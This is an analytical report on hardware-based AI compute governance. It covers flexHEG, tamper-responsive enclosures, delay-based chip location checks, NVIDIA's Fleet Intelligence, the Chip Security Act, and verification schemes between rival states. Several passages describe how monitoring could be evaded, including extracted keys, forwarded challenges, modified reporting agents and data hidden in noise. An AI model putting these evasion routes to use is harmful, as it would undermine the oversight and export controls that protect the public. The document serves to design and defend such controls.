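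At the time of the 2025 report, four commercial devices with tamper-resistant enclosures, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, two levels above the H100's. Nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless expect that nation states can probably defeat the best current designs. They say the cost per device is hard to estimate, so it is unclear how well flexHEG passes Rohlf's test.

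### Retrofitted and integrated versions

An installer could retrofit flexHEG by plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot on the server or by using one to replace an existing part, such as the network card. Retrofitting works with accelerators already in use and needs less help from their designer. It is also easier to undo, because an owner may be able to disconnect the processor from the accelerator. The enclosure has to prevent that.

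Petrie and Aarne favour the network card as the replacement. It handles traffic between racks, but GPUs within an NVL72 rack communicate over NVLink, which bypasses it. A guarantee processor on the network card would therefore need another way to observe work inside the rack, such as reading the GPUs' memory.

In the integrated version, the accelerator's designer puts the guarantee processor on the board or the main die. On the die, its signals are much harder to intercept, and it gets better access to the accelerator's data. But the integrated version takes longer to deploy, because the designer has to produce a new chip and owners have to replace their old ones.

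| Version | Estimate by Petrie and Aarne (April 2025) |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing servers | 1 to 3 years |
| Firmware or retrofitted flexHEG, if integration is straightforward | 2 to 4 years |
| Integrated flexHEG, until older chips no longer matter for leading AI work | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

The last estimate allows one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old. The 2.7-to-3.9-year figure assumes that total computing power keeps growing as fast as it has recently. If growth slows, old chips will matter for longer.

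Petrie and Aarne budget $10 million to $100 million for a development programme run without the accelerator's designer. Their estimates for the separate projects total about 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable. If serious work began in late 2026, their figures imply that a retrofit would be ready between 2028 and 2030 and the integrated version between 2030 and 2034.

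Ansari worries that integrated flexHEG may arrive too late, because governments can require such hardware only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In his pessimistic scenario that advantage erodes by about 2032, and in his optimistic one it lasts until about 2036. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but the slower estimates for integrated flexHEG fall after 2032.

Little hardware exists to evaluate so far. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. It could help verify a workload, but it lacks the enclosure and interlock. A year later, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured flexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. No newer prototype or attack test appears to be public.

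### Firmware, distributed blocks or an enclosure

| | Firmware alone | Distributed blocks | Enclosed processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against the owner | Stops most owners, but a shared bug or one defeated check may be enough | Requires thousands of changes per chip, unless the blocks share a flaw | Strong at the boundary, but one breach exposes everything inside |
| Cost | Mostly engineering, with no new parts | About 0.5% of the chip's transistors, or perhaps a few per cent | Extra processor, sensors and cooling, and harder repairs |
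| Delay | Perhaps a year at best | Several years, because it needs a new chip | 2 to 4 years for a retrofit, longer if integrated |
| Dependence on the factory | High, because the factory sets the fuses and may see device secrets | No secrets in the main design, but the foundry could alter the blocks | A separate factory can make the processor and enclosure, but someone must watch them being fitted |

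Firmware is the only one of the three that could soon cover many existing chips. Ansari suggests adapting the chips' existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and using enclosed processors for international verification. This seems sensible, since a company that attacks its own chips in its home country risks prosecution and exposure by whistleblowers.

For new accelerators, the blocks and the enclosure would work well together. An attacker who got through the enclosure would still face thousands of off-switches, and the guarantee processor could report on work that the off-switches can only allow or stop. Any design has to cover every chip powerful enough to matter. Otherwise, as Rohlf points out, an adversary will use the unprotected ones.

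### Tamper evidence or tamper response

Ansari bases his case for tamper evidence on what each kind of attacker can do. Ordinary companies will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware, and well-funded criminal or private groups could attack selected chips physically. A state's laboratory could probably open any chip, but he thinks opening thousands would be economically implausible even for a state. It is therefore enough to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and to ensure that a state's attack leaves evidence for inspectors.

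Dalrymple thinks a chip should do more than record evidence of a physical attack. It should "fail bricked", meaning that it becomes permanently useless. He wants the authority that sets the chip's limits to be able to rely on them whatever the owner does, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner.

The two positions assume different kinds of cheating. Petrie and Aarne distinguish an owner who wants to cheat undetected from one who is willing to break the rules openly. Tamper evidence can deter the first but does little to stop the second. They therefore conclude that tamper evidence is enough for verifying past work, but that a binding promise about future work requires the chip to disable itself.

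Evidence also needs time to have an effect. Suppose an owner has 10,000 accelerators in separate enclosures, and its technicians can open 60 a day. They need 167 days to open them all. If inspectors arrive after 30 days, the owner has opened 1,800, or 18%. A random check of 40 enclosures would miss all of these with a probability of

0.82^40 ≈ 0.04%

Other governments would then have more than four months to respond before the owner could free the rest.

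However, a shared firmware bug could let the owner bypass the controls on all 10,000 accelerators in an afternoon without breaking a seal. As in the earlier example, that many chips could reach the EU's training threshold in under 12 days, before a monthly inspection. Tamper evidence is therefore adequate only if an attacker has to tamper physically with each chip and the work is slow.

Tamper-evident seals are useless where inspectors can't go. If a smuggler moves chips to an unknown site, nobody will examine the seals, so a chip that can disable itself is much better protection.

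The usual objection to automatic disablement is that false alarms would destroy expensive equipment. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them a year. At an assumed $30,000 each, this would cost $3 million a year, or 0.1% of the fleet's value, which is tolerable if false alarms are that rare.

Sabotage is a more serious risk. An enemy who could trigger the mechanism remotely might destroy a country's AI data centres in minutes. Petrie and colleagues propose separating the tamper sensors and the response from the guarantee processor, so that no message could trigger the response. A state would still have to verify that the manufacturer had separated them.

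For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest the milder option of starting with locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors that erase the server's memory, and optionally its start-up code, after an unauthorised entry. This would probably suit data centres that inspectors can visit, because an authorised technician could restore the start-up code after a false alarm. Permanently disabling chips makes more sense if they are sent to places where inspectors may not be able to return.

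## Location checks and legal requirements for exported chips

Enforcing US export controls will probably be the first large use of chip verification after sale. Officials mainly want to know whether a chip is still in the country its buyer named, which is a simpler question than what firmware it runs or what work it has done.

US regulations already forbid unlicensed exports of advanced AI chips to China. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren reminds NVIDIA that a company can also break these rules by "causing, aiding, or abetting" someone else's violation. But several of an exporter's duties depend on what it knows about the final user, and a vendor that sells through distributors may know very little.

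### The evidence of smuggling

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists evidence that AI chips have been diverted to China, although NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, according to the New York Times, and Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chips for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The Financial Times found that NVIDIA chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. US prosecutors have also charged smuggling rings with trying to send China more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA processors, TRT World reports.

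Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia. The intermediary imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. He said shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

By October 2026 NVIDIA no longer claimed that there was no evidence. It told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant, a drop in the ocean beside the computing capacity China already had, according to a summary by the news site Infobae. That may be true of China's total capacity, but $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, together they would reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations in

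10^25 ÷ (33,000 × 10^15) ≈ 303,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 days

This assumes that one buyer gets all the chips and pays no black-market premium. Even a tenth of the chips could reach the threshold in five weeks.

### Timing a chip's answer

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip, because the signals don't get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake. IAPS compared several methods in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* and found delay-based location the most promising. It relies on landmarks, which are servers at known places that the verifier trusts:

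1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key, much as in attestation, and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 ms, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km in both directions together, so the chip is no further away than

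10 ms × 200 km per ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, but the verifier only needs the upper limit. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the large island off China's south coast, so a chip that responds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 ms can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

When a location check uses response time to set an upper limit on a chip's distance, an owner who adds delay only makes the chip look further away. To make it look nearer, he would have to return the answer sooner, and the signal can't travel faster than light. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports critics' concern that smugglers could fool location checks with VPNs, proxies or artificial delays. This is a fair criticism of systems that look up an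 internet address or treat the delay as the actual distance. It doesn't apply to an upper limit, because a VPN changes the apparent address but the signal still has to reach the chip and return.

A careful verifier would allow for connections faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit for a 10 ms answer to 1,500 km. That limit still rules out China in the Kuala Lumpur example.

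The time the chip takes to sign also adds to its possible distance from the landmark. If signing took 100 ms, a chip in the same building as the landmark could prove only that it was within about 10,000 km. The verifier can't safely subtract the usual signing time, because an owner who found a way to sign faster could use the time saved to make a distant chip appear closer. This is presumably why the cost estimates in the CSIS report include a firmware update for rapid location checks.

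The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need an answer within 1.4 ms to rule out a chip in China, even assuming that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre. Ordinary network delays could push a chip that hasn't been moved over that limit. A verifier could put a landmark inside or beside the data centre, but would then have to make sure the owner didn't move the landmark along with the chips.

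Delay-based location checks depend on the private key staying in the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key, he can put it on a laptop in Kuala Lumpur and send the chip to China, and the laptop will answer every challenge on time. If he can't extract it, he could leave a device in Kuala Lumpur that forwards each challenge to the chip in China. An ordinary attestation would miss this forwarding, but a delay-based check would catch it because the extra distance would delay the reply.

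### What Fleet Intelligence checks

NVIDIA already has a product that reports where chips are. In December 2025 it announced an opt-in service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for customers who want to monitor their GPUs. The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the host computer and sends data to NVIDIA's cloud service. According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent reads the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with information about the host's processor, disks, network and drivers. The agent can't change settings, so it can't slow down or stop a chip. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

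On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, Fleet Intelligence checks firmware as well as identity. According to NVIDIA, the agent runs the company's remote attestation on each GPU every day or whenever the customer asks. Passing doesn't show that the firmware enforces any rules.

NVIDIA's installation guide, *RPM Installation*, states that the agent runs without attestation on Hopper GPUs, an older generation that includes the H100s on sale in Shenzhen. It also limits attestation to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. For a Hopper GPU, the service has to rely on what the owner's computer reports. Since the agent's code is public, a dishonest owner could presumably modify it to keep reporting chips after they have left the building.

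It is unclear how Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location. In December 2025 an NVIDIA official said that the software would estimate location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World. But in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers create "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and assign their own machines to them. The agent has managed these zones since version 1.4.1, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. The notes up to version 1.9 mention a location field but don't explain how the software fills it in. A regulator should find out how the software gets the location before relying on it, because a location typed in by the customer is no stronger evidence than the customer's written declaration.

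Customers see the results on a dashboard hosted by NVIDIA, which keeps the data for 365 days by default. Since version 1.5, they can also request an inventory report as a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA. They could give this to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department. The signature would show that the report came from NVIDIA's service and hadn't been edited since, but not that the agent had sent accurate information. There seems to be no public description of a live feed to BIS.

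An owner can remove the agent with a single command, and NVIDIA would have difficulty distinguishing a machine without the agent from one that was switched off or being shipped to China. Software faults can also mislead an auditor. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that made some GB200 GPUs appear with duplicate serial numbers, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that someone had cloned a chip's identity.

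On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already covered a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

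NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is fewer than some AI developers use on their own. The company has not said when the new requirement will start or how it will verify locations during audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. Nor has it disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could stop selling to them, but that would not deter a shell company that plans to buy only once.

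### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn location checks from a condition of sale into a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions.

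Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted. It can use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the definition expressly includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Infobae also lists sworn declarations from companies and "ping" systems, in which the chip reports its location when it connects. Only one method is needed, and the Commerce Department decides which one.

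Some of these methods are much easier to evade than others. The Malaysian shell company that showed its 2,400 chips to inspectors before shipping them to China would readily have signed a declaration. It might also have passed a periodic audit if it knew when the next one was due. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be. A ping system is the hardest of these methods to evade, according to MIT Technology Review, but the committee's version of the Act doesn't require the department to choose it. The department only has to achieve reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

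BIS would also have to issue a rule requiring that it be told whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still outside prohibited countries, after a reasonable time for repairs. The rule would also require reports of any evidence of tampering, including attempts to fake a location. This is useful because BIS would learn when a chip stopped responding.

Rehman compares the deadlines with those in the original bill. The last column assumes that the committee's version becomes law in December 2026.

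| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Set up reporting of diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
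| Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate | Up to 2 years after the assessment | Up to 2 years after the assessment, and now optional | December 2030 |

According to CSIS, which analysed the 2025 version, the stronger mechanisms could include protection against tampering or a way to slow down a chip. A vendor would probably need to change its firmware or hardware to provide either. This stage therefore matters more for governance firmware than the first, whose deadline the department could meet with site visits and paper records.

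Another provision would let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks keeping this record should be compulsory. The argument is strong, because BIS needs such an inventory to notice missing chips. The record would also help inspectors under a future treaty.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the Act but looked likely to. Lawmakers want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Scott had not signalled support for the measures before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses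 Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

Eastland's sources expected the final text within days and said the bills had changed little. The White House often lobbies for late changes at this stage, and in 2025 it backed an NVIDIA-led campaign that removed another chip bill from the defence package.

Two other chip bills are in the same negotiations. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act deals with chips that leave the United States legally and are then diverted elsewhere.

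### Foster's plan for a licence to run

The Chip Security Act would help officials find out that a chip had moved, but wouldn't let them switch it off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he will propose a stricter law requiring a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae.

Foster's plan would be much closer to the offline licences that Petrie and RAND designed. A smuggled chip that fails a location check can keep computing in China, but a chip that needs a licence would stop when the licence ran out, unless someone broke the mechanism. Foster's plan would therefore depend far more on secure boot, rollback protection and tamper resistance than the Chip Security Act, which could work to some extent without any of them.

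NVIDIA is likely to resist. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A licensing scheme doesn't have to be secret, and outside experts could review it, but the risk of sabotage would remain. Location checks carry less of this risk because a failed check doesn't shut anything down.

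### Whether the checks are practical

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include NVIDIA, and other trade groups asked Congress for a technical review before legislating. In March 2026 the SIA called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) repeats that phrase in arguing against the chip bills.

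Researchers have already demonstrated delay-based location on H100s, and companies have used the technology commercially, according to Transformer. James Petrie told the same publication that NVIDIA's chips already contain the key that the method needs. However, nobody has publicly shown the method working across a large fleet whose owners are trying to defeat it.

Foster says NVIDIA's representatives were more confident in private. He recalls that when he discussed the technical side of the Act with them, their reaction was that of course they could do it. His account is weak evidence by itself, because he sponsors the bill, NVIDIA has not confirmed the conversation, and he says the company "never put anything in writing". But NVIDIA has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers and promoted it as a way to verify location, which makes it hard to argue that no acceptable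 mechanism is feasible.

CSIS warned that major chip designs take two to three years to change, far longer than the 180 days the original bill allowed. That objection applies to location checks that need new hardware. IAPS estimated that a software-based system might take as little as six months, and the committee's version of the bill allows a year.

The cost also looks manageable. IAPS estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS's estimate is higher, at under $1 million for the firmware update plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. Part of the difference may come from whether the verifier needs its own servers, since the H100 demonstration rented them from Google. Even at $12.5 million a year, a system covering 500,000 exported chips would cost $25 per chip a year, or less than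 0.1% of an assumed price of $30,000. Companies would also have to pay staff to investigate failed checks, which might well cost more than the servers.

According to Infobae's summary, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that a ping system was also the cheapest option. This is plausible because a server can challenge thousands of chips a day, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

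CSIS raises a better objection, which is that a chip's failure to respond doesn't prove it was smuggled. Some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. As with missed attestations, BIS could give connected chips a deadline to respond, perhaps 30 days, before inspecting. Isolated sites would need visits or their own landmark. A smuggler would still have a month's head start, so the main benefit would be identifying dishonest buyers before they could order again.

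Confirming a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Singapore without moving them, and the GPUs will pass every location check. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the Commerce Department responded in November 2026 by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Enforcing limits on remote use depends on cloud companies checking their customers.

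The industry's remaining worry is that foreign customers will avoid chips that report to an American company, especially after China accused NVIDIA of building in back doors. The Townhall article, by a former congressman, recalls that Congress put satellites under arms-export rules in 1998, after which foreign manufacturers developed and advertised satellites without American parts. It also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But US rules already kept NVIDIA's best chips out of China, so these sales are weak evidence of whether a customer in Malaysia or Brazil would reject a chip because of a location check.

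Some buyers may welcome the checks if they make export licences easier to get. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the new export rules were slowing business with honest customers. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

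## Verification between parties that do not trust the vendor

The United States can build its export checks around NVIDIA because it broadly trusts the company, but rival states have no vendor that both sides trust. If they agree on rules for AI, each will want evidence that the other's chips run the agreed governance firmware. A state that uses chips designed in the rival country will also want to know that those chips contain no hidden controls.

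A vendor's certificate cannot assure a party that distrusts the vendor that a chip is real and runs the agreed firmware, or that it has no hidden functions. Suppose American inspectors want to check Huawei-designed accelerators in a Chinese data centre. A valid certificate shows them only that Huawei vouched for a key. China's government could order Huawei to certify a computer that imitates a chip, or to sign a second version of the firmware without the agreed functions. China has the reverse problem with NVIDIA chips in its own data centres. If NVIDIA had built in an off-switch, every genuine chip would have it, so proving that a chip is genuine would not rule out an off-switch.

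China's question is harder to answer because it requires proving that something is absent. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford study, that this often takes an exhaustive search.

### Open designs and reproducible builds

The first step is to publish the firmware's source code and the chip's design so that experts from every side can look for hidden functions. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising starting points. They argue that companies usually design their own security hardware for milder threats and rush it to market to keep up with competitors.

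Experts can read a whole design and still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generated random numbers using constants whose origin nobody had properly explained. Anyone who had chosen those constants in a particular way could predict the numbers.

Aarne and Petrie want designers to justify each choice to the other side's experts, because a designer with an ulterior motive will struggle to explain an odd constant or circuit. The most suspicious states may accept only a new design that they helped to create. This matters most for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography.

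Published source code helps only if the chips run a binary made from it. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same binary. Ordinary software often fails this test for harmless reasons. For example, the compiler may insert the time of day, or process files in a different order on another machine. Once the vendor has removed these differences and named the exact compiler version, two rival states can do the following:

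1. Each state compiles the published source on its own computers and hashes the result.
2. If both get the hash 7c41, both adopt it as the reference value.
3. They compare their binary with the vendor's file, leaving out the signature, which they can't reproduce without the vendor's private key.
4. Each checks that the chips report 7c41 when they attest.

Each state can compile the source code itself, but both still depend on the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to another program and copies this behaviour into every new version of itself, without any trace in the source code of either. If both states used such a compiler, their hashes would match and both binaries would contain the back door. To detect this, they can build the compiler from its own source with two unrelated compilers, then use each result to build it again. The two final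 copies should be identical.

Hardware has no equivalent of this check, because a state has to destroy a chip to compare its silicon with the published layout, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two finished advanced chips are identical. They also expect leading chip companies and their governments to resist opening designs and factories to a rival. Open design is therefore realistic for a small governance processor, but probably not for a whole accelerator.

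### Joint inspection in the factory

An audit by one side may not convince the other. If American engineers examine a chip in their own laboratory and then hand it to China, Chinese engineers may suspect that the Americans altered it. The Americans may have the same suspicion if China examines the chip first. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly guarded facility where both sides examine hardware together. They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which relied on equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet facility. Work on that equipment had begun years before the treaty was signed.

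Joint inspection can also start while the factory is making the chips. For flexHEG's guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie suggest these measures, among others:

- Production machines make only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body unlocks them.
- Each major bloc keeps a person on site, and security cameras cover the rest.
- Someone other than the manufacturer tests every chip, and chips from each production line go to test sites at random.
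- Inspectors take perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for closer study. By their calculation, this gives a 63% chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.
- Each customer receives a random selection of devices.

Random allocation is cheap and makes a compromised batch much less useful. Suppose a state's agents alter 500 chips in a batch of 42,000, and the state then buys 5,000 chips from it. On average it will receive

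5,000 × 500 ÷ 42,000 ≈ 60

altered chips, too few to fill one 72-chip rack.

Both sides most need to be present at provisioning, because a vendor alone could certify imitations. After each chip generates its device secret, their inspectors can connect their own reader to it, and each side can record the chip's public key in its own register. At an assumed 30 seconds per chip, registering 42,000 chips would take 350 hours, or about nine working weeks at one station.

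Inspectors also have to recognise the same chip later. Harack and colleagues mention the low-tech method of applying adhesive glitter and photographing the pattern, which would be very hard to copy.

Each side can draw its own sample of chips for destructive testing. If they can test only one sample, neither side should control the draw. Each can choose a secret random number and publish its hash. Both then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the chips. The published hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. If one side refuses to reveal its number, the other should choose the sample.

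### Two signatures out of three

Factory inspection covers only the firmware that is on the chip that day. Anyone who can sign an update can later replace that firmware, so several parties would have to sign each change to the firmware or the rules. For example, the United States, China and an international agency could each hold one private key, and chips would accept a change once two of them had signed it.

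No single party can block a change, because the other two can approve it without him. If k of n signatures are enough, blocking a change takes n − k + 1 refusals, which here is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

Any two parties can also impose a change on the third. For example, if the agency sided with the United States, the two could sign a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in China.

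If someone destroys the agency's key, the United States and China must both sign every change, so each gains a veto. A criminal who steals the key can't change anything with it alone, but a thief working for China would give China two keys, enough to change the rules by itself.

| | Any one of three signs | Any two sign | All three sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties needed to block a change | 3 | 2 | 1 |
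| Parties needed to force a change on the rest | 1 | 2 | Impossible |
| A criminal steals one key | He can change the rules | He needs one more signature | He needs two more signatures |
| Someone destroys one key | Either remaining party can still act alone | The remaining two must agree | No more changes |

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft during the chips' service life, and the thefts are independent. The chance of losing at least two keys is

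3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

and the chance of losing all three is about 0.01%. Requiring all three signatures therefore protects better against theft. But if each key also has a 5% chance of destruction, that rule has a

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

chance of leaving the chips impossible to update. Backups reduce this risk but give thieves more copies to steal. The thefts may not be independent either, since one intelligence service could go after every key.

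The parties will want a way to replace a lost key. If two signatures are enough for this too, any two parties can expel the third by replacing its key with one of their own. One option is to require several months' notice, during which the third party can object or leave the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, so their basic plan requires every approver to sign each change. Smaller countries could share one key as a bloc. Each version of the firmware expires after a set period, such as three months, and a chip without a newer version locks down. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority can extend the old one.

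A veto could also protect a state that cheats. If one state secretly found a bug that freed its own chips from the rules, the others would want to lift the rules for themselves to keep up, but the cheating state could refuse to sign and remain the only one with unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone might make chips that enforce common rules unacceptable to many key states. If changes needed only two of three states' signatures, the other two could lift the rules together.

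### The Oxford plan for a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues doubt that rivals will soon agree on new controls inside AI chips. Adding them might need the active help of companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei, the new chips would take years to spread, and neither side could easily prove that the additions had no covert purpose. The study instead proposes separate verification hardware in ordinary data centres, along with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. In simplified form, a check would work like this:

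1. Inspectors confirm what equipment is in a state's data centre, and sensors then watch for tampering.
2. Verification devices on the network hash the data that passes between groups of chips. The verifier receives the hashes, and the state keeps the data.
3. The state later sends the data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
4. Computers there hash the data again. If the hashes match, the state has supplied the data it really used.
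5. The verifier's secret tests run on the data. Both sides see the result, and then the computers delete the data.

This would let the verifier check that a training run followed the rules without the verifier seeing the model. The network devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing processes, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory or inspect finished ones more easily. If the two sides can't agree on one device, each could install its own next to a third party's. All three should produce the same hashes, and any mismatch would alert everyone.

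Harack and colleagues estimate that separate hardware of this kind might take as little as several months of focused work. They also say that many questions about cost and difficulty remain open, so the estimate seems optimistic for the network devices. Chips in the same group may exchange too much data to record, so these devices would probably record only traffic between groups of dozens or hundreds of chips.

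Existing chips could support a version of the plan sooner. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already offer confidential computing, which can produce signed hashes of a program's code, inputs and outputs without new network devices. According to the study, this version could be rolled out quickly, but a capable state might find flaws in it. The *TEE.fail* attack supported that warning three months later.

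The neutral data centre also relies on confidential computing, so both sides still have to trust the vendor to some extent. Keeping the vendor's chips in a building where both sides can watch them makes physical attacks much harder, but a hidden flaw in the chips could still expose the data. The two sides might prefer slower chips that they had made together, at least for the most sensitive tests.

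Some activities would remain difficult to check. An AI system that uses the internet can send and receive data outside the monitored area, and a dishonest state could hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like noise. Armed forces may also refuse to reveal where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues suggest housing those chips in sealed data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container before its owner moved it to a secret place, and it would then report on its own condition. They call this idea highly speculative.

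Overall, the study rates rules about computation in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

### Signed workload records and flexHEG

Some companies already keep signed records of AI workloads, under names such as "verifiable compute". Such a system hashes the code, data and resulting model, then signs the hashes with a key that attestation links to a particular machine. A customer can later check that a model came from the stated data. Aarne and Petrie cite EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute among the commercial technologies that already provide, or are being developed to provide, some of flexHEG's features.

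Signed workload records suit a bank that wants to audit its supplier. Between rival states, they have the same weakness as other forms of attestation, because the signature depends on a key in someone else's chip. The owner can also leave workloads out of the records, and the verifier can detect this only by comparing the records with the total capacity of all the owner's chips.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of flexHEG with a separate guarantee processor. Harack and colleagues see the separate processor as an advantage because the verifier doesn't have to trust the advanced AI chip itself.

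If rivals couldn't agree on one guarantee processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. If either bloc used a back door in its own processor, the outputs would differ and the device would lock. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs didn't collude. The duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the total. But either bloc could lock every device by making its own processor give a different output.

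Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make the enclosures hard to open. This wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that built it could hide a way to restrict the other's chips.

| Scheme | What rivals have to trust | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed workload records on existing chips | The vendor's chip and keys | Report |
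| Oxford plan with existing chips | The vendor's chip, at sites both sides inspect | Report |
| Oxford plan with network devices | Jointly made or duplicated devices, and the neutral data centre | Report |
| flexHEG | A jointly reviewed processor and enclosure | Report or enforce |

Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on reporting are likely to be more stable than ones in which chips enforce the rules. If one side is caught cheating, the other can stop complying at once, so the cheater gains less of a lead. Enforcement would be better if breaking the rules for a few hours could do catastrophic damage, a scenario they didn't find particularly plausible in 2025.

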